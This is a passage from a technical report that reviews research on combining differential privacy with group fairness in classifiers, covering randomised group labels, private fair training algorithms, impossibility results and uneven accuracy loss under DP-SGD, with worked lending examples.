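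Noise may also have no effect. In another of their constructed datasets, the overall gap between groups was 26 points at every privacy budget. The gap arose because the groups had different features, although the model treated people with the same features alike whatever their group.

Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove a similar result for equal opportunity, and theirs holds even with proxies. It assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable outcome in either group. But if the training data satisfy this assumption, a model that predicts the more common outcome already treats people with the same features alike in both groups, so adding noise to the group labels doesn't change its predictions.

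Makhlouf and Arcolezi also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on real data and averaged the results over 100 runs. As the noise increased, the demographic parity gap fell from 21 to 15 points in Compas and from 13 to 9 points in LSAC, a dataset of US law students that records who passed the bar exam. In Adult, it fell only slightly. In the German credit data, it moved erratically, which they attribute to a violated assumption, since women had better outcomes than men among applicants with a poor credit history but worse outcomes among those with a good one.

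### Evidence from several attributes and methods

Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, ran broader experiments. They randomised four attributes at once with seven methods, at total privacy budgets from 0.25 to 50, and trained gradient-boosted trees. As in the later theoretical work, they added noise only to the training data and tested the models on people's true attributes.

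In Adult, the demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 37 points to about 34. The ratio of their approval rates rose from 0.44 to about 0.48, still far below four-fifths. Accuracy fell by only about 1%. The other two datasets, LSAC and a set of Texas census records on public health insurance, mostly showed small improvements. The exception was the accuracy gap in the Texas data, which grew from 17 to 30 points in favour of disabled people. Arcolezi and colleagues count this as increased favouritism towards disabled people, though it equally means the model served non-disabled people worse.

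They also proposed dividing the privacy budget in proportion to the number of values each attribute can take, instead of equally. With this division, models trained on Adult stayed slightly fairer even at a total budget of 50, which offers almost no privacy overall, probably because the data on sex were still unreliable. The four attributes were sex, race, native country and age, with 2, 5, 41 and 74 values. Sex therefore received only 2/122 of the budget, or ε = 0.82, which left about 31% of the sex labels wrong.

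Arcolezi and colleagues compared their models trained on noised data only with one trained on the original data, although a model trained without the sex attribute would also have been a natural comparison. Chen and colleagues included such a model and found that deleting the attribute narrowed the gap in Adult without reducing accuracy.

### Designing the noise to reduce unfairness

If noise in a model's inputs narrows gaps, a data holder could choose the noise to narrow them as much as possible. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh proved that their method of labelling the larger group at random does this for two groups, whichever of them has the higher rate of favourable outcomes. Members of the smaller group get their true label with probability

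1 − e^(−ε) ÷ 2

The privacy guarantee holds because a member of the larger group receives that group's label with probability 1/2, and a member of the smaller group receives it with probability e^(−ε) ÷ 2, which is exactly e^ε times smaller. At ε = 1, this method reduces a 20-point difference in past outcomes between groups that make up 20% and 80% of the population to 4.1 points in the labelled data, while ordinary randomised response reduces it to 6.4 points.

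Privacy accounts for only part of this reduction. The method's labels don't approach the true ones as ε grows, because it always mislabels half of the larger group. Even with no limit on ε, the 20-point difference would shrink to 6.7 points. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also had to require the method to use its whole privacy budget, because otherwise the best solution would be to label everyone at random, which is the same as deleting the attribute.

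A smaller difference in the data doesn't always produce a fairer model, but Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that it does under four conditions. The two models must be equally accurate, approve the same share of people as have favourable outcomes in the data, and offer the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The groups must also be the same size in both datasets. Their own method breaks this last condition. When the groups make up 20% and 80% of people and ε = 1, it labels 56% of people as members of the smaller group.

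The experimental results are still fairly good. With sex as the attribute, the method nearly halved the gaps in LSAC at large ε, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on true labels. For attributes with more than two values, such as race, the best noise was found numerically, and the method did about as well as existing methods at small ε and better at large ε.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also compared the method at ε = 1 with two established fairness techniques that use true labels. One of them, FairProjection, adjusts a trained model's predictions. On Compas, where both were 68.1% accurate, the demographic parity gap was 24.3 points with the method and 26.8 with FairProjection. On Adult, again at equal accuracy, the gaps were 11.0 and 11.5 points. These improvements are small, and a 24-point gap is still large. FairProjection also lets the user accept lower accuracy for a smaller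 gap, which a comparison at equal accuracy doesn't show.

FairBalance, the other technique, reweights the training records. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the noised model was more accurate (90.1% against 84.5%) and had a smaller gap in true positive rates (3.7 points against 8.6). On the German credit data, it was again more accurate, but the gap in true positive rates was the same, and a measure that also counts false positives was worse.

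Ghoukasian and Asoodeh used their noise in the two-step learner of Mozannar and colleagues. On LSAC, it gave smaller equalized odds gaps than randomised response at most budgets, with similar accuracy. On Adult, it did so only at larger ε. At small ε, where privacy is strongest, the model was more accurate but less fair than with randomised response. Making the labels less informative can have this drawback because the learner relies on that information to correct the model.

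### Whether local privacy improves fairness

If a model would otherwise use people's sex or race to make decisions, randomising that attribute in the training data often makes the decisions slightly more equal. The experiments with noised inputs support this claim, which is narrower than Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's conclusion that local privacy is "a beneficial alternative" to the central model. They say the central model can harm fairness.

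This result has little relevance to US lenders, whose models are not allowed to use race or sex as inputs. Randomising the label affects such a model only if the lender uses the label to constrain training, in which case the noise loosens the constraint. The result is more relevant to hospitals, which may have good medical reasons to include sex or age in a model, but those are also reasons not to randomise them.

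The improvement also has the same source as fairness through unawareness. Makhlouf and Arcolezi point out that setting ε to zero is equivalent to removing the attribute from the data. Noise at a higher ε partly removes it, so the model relies less on the label, but every proxy remains. Correcting for proxies requires knowing how they relate to the sensitive attribute, and the noise obscures that relationship.

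The best reply is to randomise the proxies as well. *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2023) compares randomising one attribute with randomising several, using synthetic data, Adult and Compas. Randomising several reduced the gaps between groups more. This was done either by adding noise to each attribute separately, which breaks the correlations between them, or by treating each combination of attributes as a single value, which avoids this. The choice affected fairness only at large ε. The noise usually changed outcomes for only one group, and which group depended heavily on how common the favourable outcome was.

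Randomising proxies addresses the objection, and people may want those attributes protected anyway. On the Adult dataset, Arcolezi and colleagues lost only about 1% of accuracy by randomising race, age and native country along with sex. But somebody has to identify the proxies first, and a lender's strongest proxies may include income or postcode, which it has other reasons to use. The noise also has to hide most of what a proxy reveals, and the lender could achieve much the same as adding that much noise by deleting the proxy.

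Arcolezi and colleagues make a more modest claim that is easier to defend, that differential privacy doesn't necessarily make models less fair. Their results mostly support this for models that take the randomised attributes as inputs. An organisation that already uses such a model can protect people's attributes in the training data without expecting wider gaps between groups, provided it checks the result against people's true groups, because the overall gap can reverse when the data contain proxies for group membership.

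## Training by a data holder who adds the noise

A data holder who sees everyone's true group can train or correct the model on accurate data and add noise only to the quantities that shape the finished model. A modeller with randomised labels, by contrast, has to work around errors in a large share of the records. Jagielski and colleagues designed two algorithms for such a data holder, both of which aim for equalized odds and give attribute-level privacy. The data holder could be a regulator that knows people's race and receives their features and outcomes from a lender. One algorithm adds noise to a small table and is accurate, but it needs every new applicant's group to make a decision. The other works like a game between two players and does not need the group, but it takes far more data.

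### Adding noise to a table of predictions

The table method corrects an existing model:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on people's features and outcomes, without the sensitive attribute.
2. Calculate the share of people with each combination of prediction, group and outcome. With two groups, there are eight shares.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 2 ÷ (mε) to each share, where m is the number of people.
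4. From the noised shares, choose four probabilities of final approval, one for each combination of prediction and group.

The scale contains a 2 because changing one person's group lowers one share by 1/m and raises another by 1/m. At ε = 1, the noise changes each count by an average of two people, up or down. Step 4 is a *linear program*, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear limits. Here the sum is the expected number of mistakes, and the limits keep the gaps in true and false positive rates within a tolerance γ. Mozannar and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment in their second step, but they use randomised labels.

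In the loan example, the true positive rates are 75% for group 0 and 55% for group 1, and the false positive rates are 25% and 17.5%. Suppose that a default costs the lender twice as much as turning away someone who would repay, γ is zero, and there is no noise. The program then keeps 74% of the approvals in group 0 and all of those in group 1, and approves 1.2% of the people in group 1 whom the model had rejected. Both groups end up with a true positive rate of 55.6% and a false positive rate of 18.5%. The lender cancels 1,244 loans in group 0 and grants 15 more in group 1.

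If both mistakes count equally, approving everyone equalises the rates with the fewest mistakes. The table method can only adjust the predictions of a model trained without regard to fairness, so it can do much worse than a model trained to be fair. Jagielski and colleagues therefore compare it only with the same correction without noise.

By that standard, the noise adds little error. At ε = 1, it would typically move the lender's estimated gap in true positive rates by 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 points from chance variation in who applies. With randomised labels at the same ε, the total error is 4.0 points.

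Jagielski and colleagues also prove worst-case bounds. Let k be the number of groups and n the number of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. With probability at least 1 − β,

extra error ≤ 24k ln(4k/β) ÷ (mε)

gap ≤ γ + 8 ln(4k/β) ÷ [nε − 4 ln(4k/β)]

For 10,000 people in two groups, with ε = 1 and 500 people (5%) in the smallest combination, there is a 95% probability that the correction adds at most 2.4 percentage points of error and that the gap exceeds γ by at most 8.5 points.

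Noise alone would typically change a rate among 500 people by only about half a point. Much of the 8.5 points comes from a deliberate allowance of 4 ln(4k/β) ÷ (nε), here 4.1 points, which the program adds to its tolerance so that the noise does not rule out the best fair solution. Because the program minimises mistakes, it will tend to use this allowance, so the true gap will often be about 4 points above γ. A data holder who cares more about fairness could drop the allowance. A solution would still exist, because approving everyone always satisfies the limits, but the guarantee on accuracy would no longer apply.

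### A game between a learner and an auditor

The other algorithm trains a fair model from the start, and the model does not take the group as an input. Jagielski and colleagues describe it as a game between a Learner, who proposes classifiers, and an Auditor, who sets penalties for unfairness. Both players are parts of the data holder's program. The Learner tries to minimise, and the Auditor to maximise,

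error + sum of [penalty × (gap − γ)]

With two groups there are four penalties, one for each direction of the gap in each of the two rates. Their total cannot exceed a number B. Each round has three steps:

1. The Auditor divides the penalties, giving most weight to the limits that earlier classifiers broke by most.
2. The Learner picks a classifier that does well under those penalties. The choice is random, and better classifiers are exponentially more likely, which hides the effect of any one person's group.
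3. The program measures the new classifier's gaps, adds Laplace noise, and passes the noised gaps to the Auditor.

The first step of Mozannar and colleagues' method also raises penalties from round to round, but it needs no noise between rounds because its labels are already randomised. In both methods, the finished model picks one of the classifiers at random for each decision.

The bounds depend on the complexity of the classifiers, measured by their VC dimension d, which for a linear model is the number of features plus one. Here q is the share of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. The table compares the two methods for 10,000 people in two groups, with ε = 1, q = 5% and, for the game, a linear model with ten features. Its bounds omit constants and logarithms.

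| | Table method | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the group at decision time | Yes | No |
| Compared with | The same correction without noise | The best fair model |
| Bound on extra error | k ÷ (mε) = 0.02 points | (B ÷ q) √(kd ÷ (mε)) = 94 points × B |
| Bound on the gap beyond γ | 1 ÷ (qmε) = 0.2 points | 1/B + (1 ÷ q) √(kd ÷ (mε)) = 100/B + 94 points |

These bounds are not useful for the game, since no gap can exceed 100 points. Reducing both to about 5 points would require B = 20 and 1.4 billion people, and more once the omitted terms are included. The bounds are still a guide to how the need for data grows.

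The size of the smallest combination of group and outcome matters because it is the denominator of a rate. If 500 members of group 1 would repay, moving one of them to group 0 changes group 1's true positive rate by up to 0.2 percentage points. If only 50 would repay, the rate changes by up to 2 percentage points, and the noise has to hide a change that large. In the table method, only the number of people in that combination matters, so if the combination is half as common, the same fairness bound requires twice as many people overall, compared with four times as many in the game.

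Jagielski and colleagues tried both methods on Communities and Crime, a dataset of about 2,000 US communities, where the task is to predict whether a community has a high rate of violent crime. The table method gave good combinations of accuracy and fairness at meaningful privacy budgets. The game did so only at budgets that the researchers call unreasonable. They calculate that a dataset ten times as large, made by copying every record, would give the same results with meaningful values of ε. About 20,000 records is a modest amount of data for a large lender, and far fewer than the bounds suggest are needed.

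### The trade-off that needs all three goals

A larger B lets the Auditor punish unfairness more severely, which narrows the gap. Without privacy, the only drawback is a longer running time, because the program can run more rounds until the players settle. With privacy, every round uses part of the privacy budget, so more rounds mean more noise in each. Doubling B then halves the 1/B part of the bound on the gap but doubles the bound on the error.

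Dropping any one of the three goals, privacy, fairness or accuracy, removes the problem. Without privacy, the program can run for longer, and without fairness, it needs no penalties. If accuracy doesn't matter, it can approve everyone.

This might be a weakness of only one algorithm, since a bound on how badly one method can do does not show that every method must do as badly. Jagielski and colleagues give a small example as further evidence. Suppose a lender can switch at random between two models, one that rejects everyone and one that approves everyone with a certain feature. The second model's gap in false positive rates between groups exactly equals the tolerance γ. If one person's group then changes, the gap slightly exceeds γ.

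If decisions cannot depend on the group, the lender has to use the second model less often, by a fraction of roughly 1/(γm). If they can, the lender can occasionally approve members of the other group just for belonging to it, and a fraction of roughly 1/m is enough. With m = 10,000 people and a tolerance γ of 1 percentage point, one person's group can change the lowest achievable error by about 1 percentage point in the first case and 0.01 points in the second. To publish that error privately, a data holder would need about 100 times as much noise in the first case as in the second.

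The example covers only false positive rates and estimation of the best achievable error. But it suggests that privacy and a tight tolerance are hardest to combine when decisions must ignore the group, as they must in US lending. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that this requirement may be extremely burdensome for private training on small datasets.

### Neural networks and fairness penalties

The Learner's exact random choice among all classifiers is too slow for large models. Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning*, put a similar idea into the ordinary training of neural networks. Their method adds a penalty to the training objective for each difference between a group's average result and the whole population's. It then alternates between two updates:

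1. Adjust the network to reduce its mistakes plus the penalties, using a small random batch of records at a time.
2. After each pass through the data, raise the penalties on the differences that remain.

Under attribute-level privacy, only the terms that depend on people's groups need noise. The method limits how much each person can contribute to those terms and then adds Gaussian noise, while the part of the objective that measures mistakes stays exact. The noise in the first update is proportional to

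limit × largest penalty ÷ (members of the smallest group in the batch − 1)

In a batch of 256 people, a group that makes up 20% of the data has about 51 members, and one that makes up 5% has about 13. The noise is four times as large in the second case. The size of the smallest group depends on people's private labels, so a careful data holder would set the noise from a public lower bound on that size.

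A low limit on each person's contribution distorts the fairness terms, while a high limit requires more noise. On a bank marketing dataset with age as the sensitive attribute, Tran and colleagues got the best results with limits between 10 and 20. At ε = 1, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and its fairness gaps were competitive with those of fair models trained without privacy.

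The gaps were also much smaller than those from the first, label-blind step of Mozannar and colleagues' approach, which trains on randomised labels. But that method also protects people from the data holder, and the difference is partly due to this stronger protection. Accuracy fell slightly as ε rose, since less noise lets the method enforce fairness more strictly. Privacy slowed training. For a network with ten hidden layers and batches of 256, one pass took 11.8 seconds instead of 0.17 on a 2013 laptop. Adding the fairness penalties to private training took almost no extra time.

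This method has no proof that training settles on a good solution. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta, 2022) lists eight earlier methods and reports that none has such a proof for training in small batches, which large models need. Such a proof is difficult because a group's approval rate is a ratio, and when it is calculated from the few group members in a small batch, it can be far from the true rate.

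Lowy and colleagues penalise a different quantity, the statistical dependence between decisions and groups:

sum over decisions and groups of [P(decision, group)² ÷ (P(decision) × P(group))] − 1

This is zero exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, it equals

gap² × q(1 − q) ÷ [P(Ŷ = 1) P(Ŷ = 0)]

where q is now the share of people in group 1. In the loan example it is 0.026. If group 1 made up 2% of applicants instead of 20%, the same gap of 20 points would give about 0.003. The penalty therefore puts much less pressure on the model to treat a small group fairly, unless the data holder gives it more weight.

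This quantity can be rewritten, using a set of auxiliary numbers, as an average over individual people, so a random batch gives the right direction on average. The algorithm changes the model to reduce the objective and the auxiliary numbers to increase it. It adds Gaussian noise to the fairness part of both steps. Lowy and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where small changes to the model no longer help, and that it gets closer with more people and a larger ε. That point may not be the best model, and the proof does not bound the gap between groups.

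They tested logistic regression on Adult, an updated version of Adult, and datasets on credit card defaults and Parkinson's disease, with gender as the sensitive attribute and ε between 0.5 and 9. At the same accuracy, their models had smaller gaps than two methods by Tran and colleagues at every privacy budget. They report an average improvement in demographic parity of 80% over the penalty method described above, with a median of 66%. For equalized odds, which they tested on Adult and the credit card data, the average improvement was 97% and the median 90%. Their method also beat the one by Jagielski and colleagues on equalized odds. These are relative figures, so the gap may have shrunk only slightly where it was already small.

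Lowy and colleagues also trained a network with 1.6 million parameters to sort photographs of faces into nine age groups, with five racial categories as the sensitive attribute. The earlier methods were unstable on this task and mostly put every photograph in the same age group, while theirs produced usable models. But it needed ε between 10 and 100, where the formal guarantee offers almost no protection.

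### Decisions with more than two outcomes

Some decisions have several possible outcomes, such as which of six loan products to offer. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) presents a correction that extends demographic parity to such decisions, so that both groups receive each outcome equally often, within a tolerance. The method protects the whole record, which the methods above were not built to do, but it needs the applicant's group at decision time.

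The data holder first trains a private model on people whose outcomes are known, to estimate the probability of each outcome. A second set of people needs only features and groups, because demographic parity doesn't involve true outcomes. From this set the data holder calculates group shares with added noise and fits an adjustment for each outcome by noisy gradient steps. If the model assigns the most expensive loan to group 1 too often, the adjustment lowers that loan's score for group 1 and raises it for group 0. No one is in both sets, so the total privacy budget is the larger of the two budgets, not their sum.

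Say and colleagues prove that the expected gap exceeds the tolerance by at most a constant times log(N) ÷ √N, where N is the size of the second set. The best methods without privacy achieve 1 ÷ √N, so in theory privacy adds only a logarithmic factor, but that factor matters at ordinary sizes. With N = 2,000, log(N) ÷ √N is 0.17 and 1 ÷ √N is 0.02. These figures leave out the constants, which also differ.

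In practice the noise had a much smaller effect. The test data were 10,000 artificial records with six outcomes, and 2,000 of the records were in the second set. At ε = 0.46, the private version stayed very close to the non-private one for every tolerance tested, even when group and outcome were almost perfectly linked. However, the artificial data were favourable in one respect, because the two groups were equally large and the smallest group was therefore as large as possible.

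On Adult, at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, the method made fewer mistakes than the methods of Lowy and colleagues and of Tran and colleagues, with similar or smaller gaps. The results were similar on the credit card and Parkinson's data. Part of the advantage may come from using the group at decision time, which the other methods don't do. Say and colleagues leave the case where the model uses only the other features to future work, so their method does not yet help a US lender. Each of these methods has outperformed its predecessors in tests run by its own designers, often on the same few datasets, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

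### Why guaranteed fairness rules out a useful model

None of these methods guarantees a gap of exactly zero, and there is a mathematical reason. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that pure differential privacy, with δ = 0, can rule out exactly equal error rates even for an algorithm that knows the whole population. Later papers put the result in starker terms, stating that no classifier that satisfies both pure differential privacy and exact equal opportunity can be more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

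Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the original proof. It relies on a dataset on which a certain classifier is supposed to be unfair, but the true positive rate there is 100% in both groups. Agarwal's own proof repairs the result and goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a private algorithm sometimes produces a certain model from one dataset. It must then sometimes produce the same model from any neighbouring dataset, because e^ε times zero is still zero.
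2. A chain of small changes connects any dataset to any other. The algorithm must therefore sometimes produce that model from every possible dataset.
3. If the algorithm guarantees fairness, the model has to be fair on every possible dataset.
4. Any model that treats some people differently is unfair on some dataset. Take one that rejects a certain kind of applicant in group 0 and approves another kind in group 1. Now imagine a population where almost everyone in group 0 is of the first kind and would repay, and almost everyone in group 1 is of the second kind and would default.
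5. Only models that give everyone the same answer remain.

In the loan example, this would mean approving everyone and being right 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the lender's current model.

The proof works for any finite ε, even 100, because it depends on a strict requirement that certain models never appear, not on how much noise the algorithm adds. The argument also largely carries over to attribute-level privacy, where only the group labels can change. If a model approves some of the people who would repay and rejects others, some assignment of group labels puts all the approved ones in group 1 and all the rejected ones in group 0. The only useful models the algorithm can still output are those that make no mistakes on the training data.

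*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some populations, exact equal opportunity rules out useful accuracy even without a privacy requirement. The conflict between exact fairness and privacy depends on the task. According to *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020), perfect fairness and privacy can be compatible when the task is to select people from a pool at random, with higher chances for those with higher scores.

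### Setting a tolerance that a private model can meet

Allowing a small gap does not by itself avoid the impossibility result, because the model in step 4 of Agarwal's proof has a gap of nearly 100 points. A rule that the gap must never exceed 5 points is therefore as incompatible with pure differential privacy as a rule that it must be zero.

Cummings and colleagues proved that a private algorithm can be accurate and approximately fair if it is allowed a small chance of failure. The table method of Jagielski and colleagues achieves this with pure differential privacy, and its bound on the gap holds with probability 1 − β. An unusually large draw of noise can still produce a very unfair model, as the proof requires.

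*Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) says instead that the algorithms of Jagielski and colleagues escape because they use (ε, δ)-differential privacy. That is true of the game but not of the table method. A positive δ does offer a second way out, though, because it lets the data holder limit the size of the noise, so that the noised shares are never wrong by more than a known amount. With enough people in every group, the gap then always stays within a tolerance, and the small chance of failure applies to the privacy guarantee instead of the fairness guarantee.

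A regulator who sets a tolerance should therefore also say how often a model may miss it. The table below gives the number of people each choice requires under the bound for the table method, at ε = 1, with two groups, γ = 0 and 5% of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome.

| Largest gap allowed | Met with 95% probability | Met with 99% probability | Met with 99.9% probability |
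|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8,500 | 11,200 | 15,100 |
| 5 points | 16,600 | 21,900 | 29,500 |
| 1 point | 81,600 | 107,500 | 144,500 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes less than twice as many people, while tightening the tolerance from 5 points to 1 point takes about five times as many. Halving ε doubles the number of people needed in every case. These are worst-case numbers for a method that uses group membership when making decisions. A lender that is not allowed to use it would probably need more data for the same tolerance.

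The bound also covers only the people in the training data. With 16,600 people, the smallest combination contains about 830, and chance alone can move a rate among 830 new applicants by nearly 2 points. A data holder who must keep the gap among future applicants below 5 points should therefore aim for a smaller gap in training.

If the data holder tested each finished model on the true labels and withheld any that exceeded the tolerance, the decision to withhold would depend on people's exact groups. Some models could also never come out of some datasets but could come out of others, which pure differential privacy forbids. The test therefore needs its own noise and its own share of the privacy budget, and the noise means it will occasionally pass a model that exceeds the tolerance.

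## Protecting whole records: private training and synthetic data

A hospital that publishes a model trained on patient records needs whole-record protection, which attribute-level methods don't provide. For neural networks, the standard method is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD). It doesn't use group labels, but it can reduce accuracy much more for some groups than for others. Many papers call this effect "disparate impact", but it is not the legal doctrine of that name, so this report calls it *uneven accuracy loss*.

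### How DP-SGD works

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights. For each training example, the program calculates a *gradient*, which shows how changing each weight would change the network's error on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a random batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, describe the private version:

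1. Draw a random batch of records and calculate each record's gradient.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit S to length S, keeping its direction. This step is called *clipping*.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation z × S to each number in the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights by a small multiple of the result, called the learning rate.
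5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and repeat.

Clipping ensures that no record can change the sum by more than S, so noise proportional to S can hide any one record's contribution.

Suppose a batch contains eight loan applicants from group 0 and two from group 1, and the model has two weights. Each applicant in group 0 has a gradient of length 1 that affects only the first weight. The model still makes large errors on group 1, so each applicant in that group has a gradient of length 4 that affects only the second weight. With z = 0.8, the sums are as follows.

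| | Group 0's contribution | Group 1's contribution | Typical noise in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| DP-SGD with a limit of 4 | 8 | 8 | 3.2 |
| DP-SGD with a limit of 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |

In ordinary training, both groups influence the update equally. A limit of 1 cuts group 1's contribution to a quarter, so the update mainly reduces errors on group 0. The noise is then 10% of group 0's contribution and 40% of group 1's. With a limit of 4, the groups again have equal influence, but the noise is 40% of each group's contribution. The lower limit therefore reduces the relative noise only for group 0, and a data holder who chooses the limit for overall accuracy may well favour the larger group.

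### The first evidence

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied the effect most closely on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary network recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, while one trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, and so did noise alone. Accuracy fell much further when the two were combined. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that gradients for the 8s are large enough to overcome the noise unless they are clipped. Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but increased ε.

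The same pattern appeared in less artificial tasks. A network that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. A network that judged whether tweets were positive or negative lost more accuracy on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000. Groups that the ordinary model already served worse tended to lose the most. One exception was a set of wildlife photographs in which reptiles were fairly rare, but the private network still recognised them well.

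In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) object that some of these experiments created small groups artificially and treated the classes a model predicts as if they were groups of people. This is a fair criticism of the MNIST result, because misreading an 8 as a 3 is an error about the outcome, whereas in lending the question is whether the model makes more errors about one group's repayments than another's.

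### Why some groups lose more

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute most of the effect to group size. With 500 examples of the digit 8, a random batch of 256 contains only two or three 8s, so the network depends heavily on the gradient from each one. But size can't be the whole explanation. Demelius and colleagues cite later experiments by Farrand and colleagues in which even slight imbalances produced uneven losses, and others by Xu, Du and Wu in which the larger group lost more because its gradients were longer.

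Gradient length is a more direct cause. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) builds on a derivation by Tran, Dinh and Fioretto that separates the harm from clipping from the harm from noise at each training step. Clipping mainly harms groups with long gradients, and a group's gradients can be long simply because its members have larger input values. Noise mainly harms groups whose error rises steeply when the weights move away from their best values.

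A group also loses more if many of its members are close to the decision boundary. Suppose noise shifts each credit score by up to 10 points, and 30% of group 1 but only 10% of group 0 score within 10 points of the cut-off. The noise could then change decisions for three times as large a share of group 1 as of group 0, even if the groups were the same size.

Esipova and colleagues argue that the main cause is a change in the direction of the update. In the loan example, a limit of 1 changes the ratio between the groups' contributions from 1:1 to 4:1, so the model learns mostly about group 0. If clipping only shortened the update, a higher learning rate could compensate. Noise is as likely to push the weights one way as the other, so much of it cancels out over many steps, whereas errors in direction accumulate.

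They tested this by training two networks on MNIST without noise, with 8s making up about 1% of the images. One used updates with the correct direction but the shorter length that clipping produces, and it recognised 93.5% of 8s. The other used the clipped direction at full length and recognised only 84.1%. Accuracy on the digit 2 was 99.0% for the first network and 96.8% for the second.

These explanations overlap. A network learns a small group slowly, so the group's gradients stay large. Clipping then shrinks them most, which shifts the update towards the larger groups. The experiment identifies the step where most of the harm occurs, but group size may still be the initial cause.

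### Changing how gradients are limited

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes a separate clipping limit for each group. The method requires everyone's group label during training, but many lenders lack these labels or believe they may not use them.

Esipova and colleagues adapted a method that needs no labels. It multiplies every gradient by the same factor, S ÷ Z, where Z is an estimate of the longest gradient's length. Only gradients longer than Z need clipping, so the update mostly keeps its direction. The program adjusts Z during training using a noised count of long gradients, which adds very little to the privacy loss. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at ε = 5.9 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the network sorts by gender, at ε = 2.5. In CelebA, pictures of people wearing glasses are rarer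 and harder to classify.

| Training method | MNIST, digit 2 | MNIST, digit 8 | CelebA, no glasses | CelebA, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| DP-SGD with a limit for each group | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| DP-SGD with uniform scaling | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Uniform scaling did best for every group, although accuracy on the digit 8 was still 19 points below the ordinary network's. For a fixed Z, uniform scaling is equivalent to standard DP-SGD with a higher limit and a lower learning rate, because multiplying every gradient by S ÷ Z and adding noise suited to a limit of S gives exactly S ÷ Z times the update of DP-SGD with a limit of Z. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from better values for these two settings, which a data holder could also find by tuning DP-SGD.

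### What theory predicts

Much of the earlier theory assumed smoother or simpler models than real neural networks. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a small network that classifies inputs made up of an informative feature and random background. They prove an upper limit on each group's error, and the part of it due to privacy noise is proportional to

1 ÷ (group's share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio)

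The clipping factor is the clipping limit S divided by the combined size of the feature and the background. The feature-to-noise ratio is the size of the feature divided by the privacy noise. A group therefore does badly if it is small, if clipping shortens its gradients a lot, or if the feature that identifies its outcomes is faint. If two groups differ only in size, with 80% and 20% of the data, this part of the bound is four times as high for the smaller group.

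The formula also shows that changing the clipping limit cannot fully solve the problem. A higher limit raises the clipping factor but requires proportionally more noise, which lowers the feature-to-noise ratio, so the product of the two stays the same. The limit still affects the rest of the error, including how fast the network learns.

A private model may be less accurate for some people even within a well-represented group. When Xu and Chen trained a network with differential privacy on MNIST, most of the digits it misread were poorly written. A model might similarly misclassify a patient with an unusual form of a common disease, and its average accuracy for the patient's sex or race would not show this.

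Xu and Chen's proof applies only when the network has two layers, different features have nothing in common, the features are larger than the noise, and each batch contains at least a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. The results concern the network's loss, a continuous measure of error, rather than its accuracy. They explain how uneven losses can arise, but they can't predict the size of the gap in a hospital's model.

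Xu and Chen also examined pre-training a network on public data before adjusting it privately, a popular remedy for the accuracy loss. Pre-training can help because the network starts with useful features and needs fewer noisy steps, but the benefit depends on how similar the public and private data are. When Xu and Chen trained a network on ordinary photographs and then adjusted it privately to rotated ones, accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. A group whose records look unlike the public data may therefore gain little from pre-training.

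Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, reach a more reassuring result for simpler models. With high probability,

change in fairness due to privacy ≤ K × √p ÷ (n × ε)

where n is the number of records and p the number of weights in the model. K is larger when many people are close to the decision boundary, and it also depends on δ and on how the model measures error. The bound covers demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and differences in accuracy.

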